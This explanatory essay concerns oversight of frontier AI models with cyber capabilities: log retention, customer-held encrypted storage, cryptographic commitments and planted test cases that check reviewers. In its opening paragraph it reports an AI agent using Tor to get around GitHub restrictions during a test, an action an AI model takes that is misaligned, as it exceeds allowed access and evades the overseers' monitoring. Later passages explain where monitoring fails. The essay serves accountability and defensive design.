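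AISI reacted fastest, though partly by luck. Its general network monitoring raised an alert when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project. If it had used ordinary connections, the alert might have come later. AISI had no monitor on the test itself, and it acknowledges that one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

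The public knows about the Hugging Face incident only because the two companies chose to disclose it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that no existing policy on frontier models would have required them to tell even a government. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI covered 7 to 13 July. METR did not choose those dates, which excluded both the missed warning of 27 June and the alert of 19 July. To find out why people ignored an alarm, outside reviewers need to be able to examine the period before the damage began.

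### What stored prompts expose

The records that let a reviewer find misuse would also be valuable to a thief, because a red team's prompts may describe unfixed flaws and include the code to exploit them. Open-source fixes typically take two weeks, so a log that keeps prompts for 30 days would describe many flaws that an attacker could still use.

Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for Mythos-class models on 9 June, even for business customers that previously had none. It argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one gets through. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

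Thirty days is still short for an investigation, since a developer that deletes data on that schedule has to find most problems before then. If Anthropic had deleted its own test transcripts after 30 days, the April runs would have been gone by July. The company can keep customers' data longer when its automated systems flag something, but that does not help with misuse the systems miss.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms found even that period too long. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention for their own internal work. Cyber Verification Program members who have an exemption can do the same with Mythos.

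Anthropic says that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not sufficient, but that is roughly how it monitors an exempt customer. The real-time classifiers still run, though Anthropic has relaxed some of them for a vetted red team. Customers with the most dangerous access can therefore also leave the least evidence of how they used it.

OpenAI keeps prompts and answers in its monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can exclude theirs. OpenAI may withdraw a customer's exemption to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff can then read content that a classifier has flagged. However, it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to an honest company, which may learn that someone has stolen its credentials, but it would also warn a dishonest company to stop.

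### Storage under the customer's control

Both developers now propose to separate automated monitoring from human access to the data. In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store its records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any alerts to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic developed the scheme with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

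OpenAI's version is Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's 30-day rule, although Anthropic announced its own alternative soon afterwards. The customer can keep the content on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under keys that only the customer holds. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can still restrict the account based on these, and a customer who disagrees can choose to share the evidence.

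These designs reduce the danger of the developer keeping many customers' secrets in one large store. They also work well when a credential is stolen, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows its staff's habits better than the developer does.

Logs and review work less well when the misuse comes from the customer. If alerts go only to the customer, the reviewer may report to the person who triggered them. In a large bank, a separate security department can investigate a rogue tester. At a six-person testing firm, the alert may go to the rogue tester, and if the firm's owner is selling exploits, no honest person will see the alert.

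OpenAI's signal is an improvement because someone outside the customer at least learns of an alert. But a red team's ordinary work might trigger a signal such as "cyberattack, high severity" every day. Without knowing the target or seeing the written permission, OpenAI could hardly tell a legitimate test from a crime. Members of the most permissive tiers could reasonably be required to let an outside reviewer, bound by confidentiality, open the records after a serious alert.

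### Proving that a secret power stayed within limits

Courts have a similar problem with surveillance orders, which must stay secret during an investigation but eventually need public scrutiny. In 2016 American law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data on 57,392 accounts. The public knows this only because Google published it voluntarily. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, says judges often seal the orders behind such requests and then forget to unseal them. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order.

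*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a cryptographic version of that idea. When a judge issues a secret order, the court computes a short code, called a commitment, from the order and a random number, and posts it to a public ledger that nobody can erase. The code reveals nothing about the order, but if the court later releases the order and the number, anyone can check that they match the code. The court therefore cannot substitute a different order or deny that one existed without being detected.

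The police and the company that holds the data also post commitments. They then prove that the data request fits the judge's order by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A third technique, multiparty computation, lets courts calculate joint statistics without showing one another their figures. The public could learn, for example, how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times, but not which judges or whose data.

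Such a system should make some abuses much harder. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under their design, a forged order would have no matching entry from a court. In tests, the methods ran fast enough for the federal judiciary, which has about 900 judges. MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reports that the team hoped to build a prototype with particular judges, so the work shows that the computing is practical but doesn't show that courts would use the system.

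Frankle and colleagues also concede that no technology can force people to record what really happened. Their design can reveal a mismatch between entries, but if an officer persuades a friend at a telephone company to read out someone's call records and neither of them logs it, the ledger will have no entries to compare.

Every request to a hosted model passes through the AI developer's servers, so the servers could create the commitments automatically, without relying on the user's honesty. The customer could keep the full records, and the developer only the commitments. If the customer later altered a record to hide misuse, it would no longer match its commitment, and if the customer deleted one, the developer could see that it was missing. Anyone who stole the commitments would learn nothing about unrepaired flaws. Neither company's announcement of customer-controlled storage mentions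 such a check.

A customer could also commit in advance to a list of systems it may attack, then prove that each request named a target on the list. The proof would not show whether the request named the real target, whether the client's permission was forged, or whether someone wanted an exploit for a good reason. The developer would still control the server, so it could leave its own employees' requests out of the ledger. Frankle and colleagues assume that courts follow the rules even if the police and companies do not. For unfiltered models, someone other than the developer would have to take the court's role.

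### Counting removals

Outsiders could also judge these programmes better if they knew how many users the developers have removed and why. Anthropic's programme rules allow removals but give no count. OpenAI's total of 2,000 organisations and workspaces is for those using Daybreak, so it doesn't show how many have lost access.

Even a published count of removals would be hard to interpret alone. A developer that removed nobody in a year might have honest members or monitoring that misses all misuse. To tell the difference, it could have a trusted team plant harmless imitations of misuse in approved accounts without warning the reviewers. OpenAI is already adding automated probes that test whether the controls on its research systems work. Customers would have some reason to believe a developer that reported no real misuse all year if its reviewers had caught 18 of 20 planted cases, but very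 little reason if they had caught only two.
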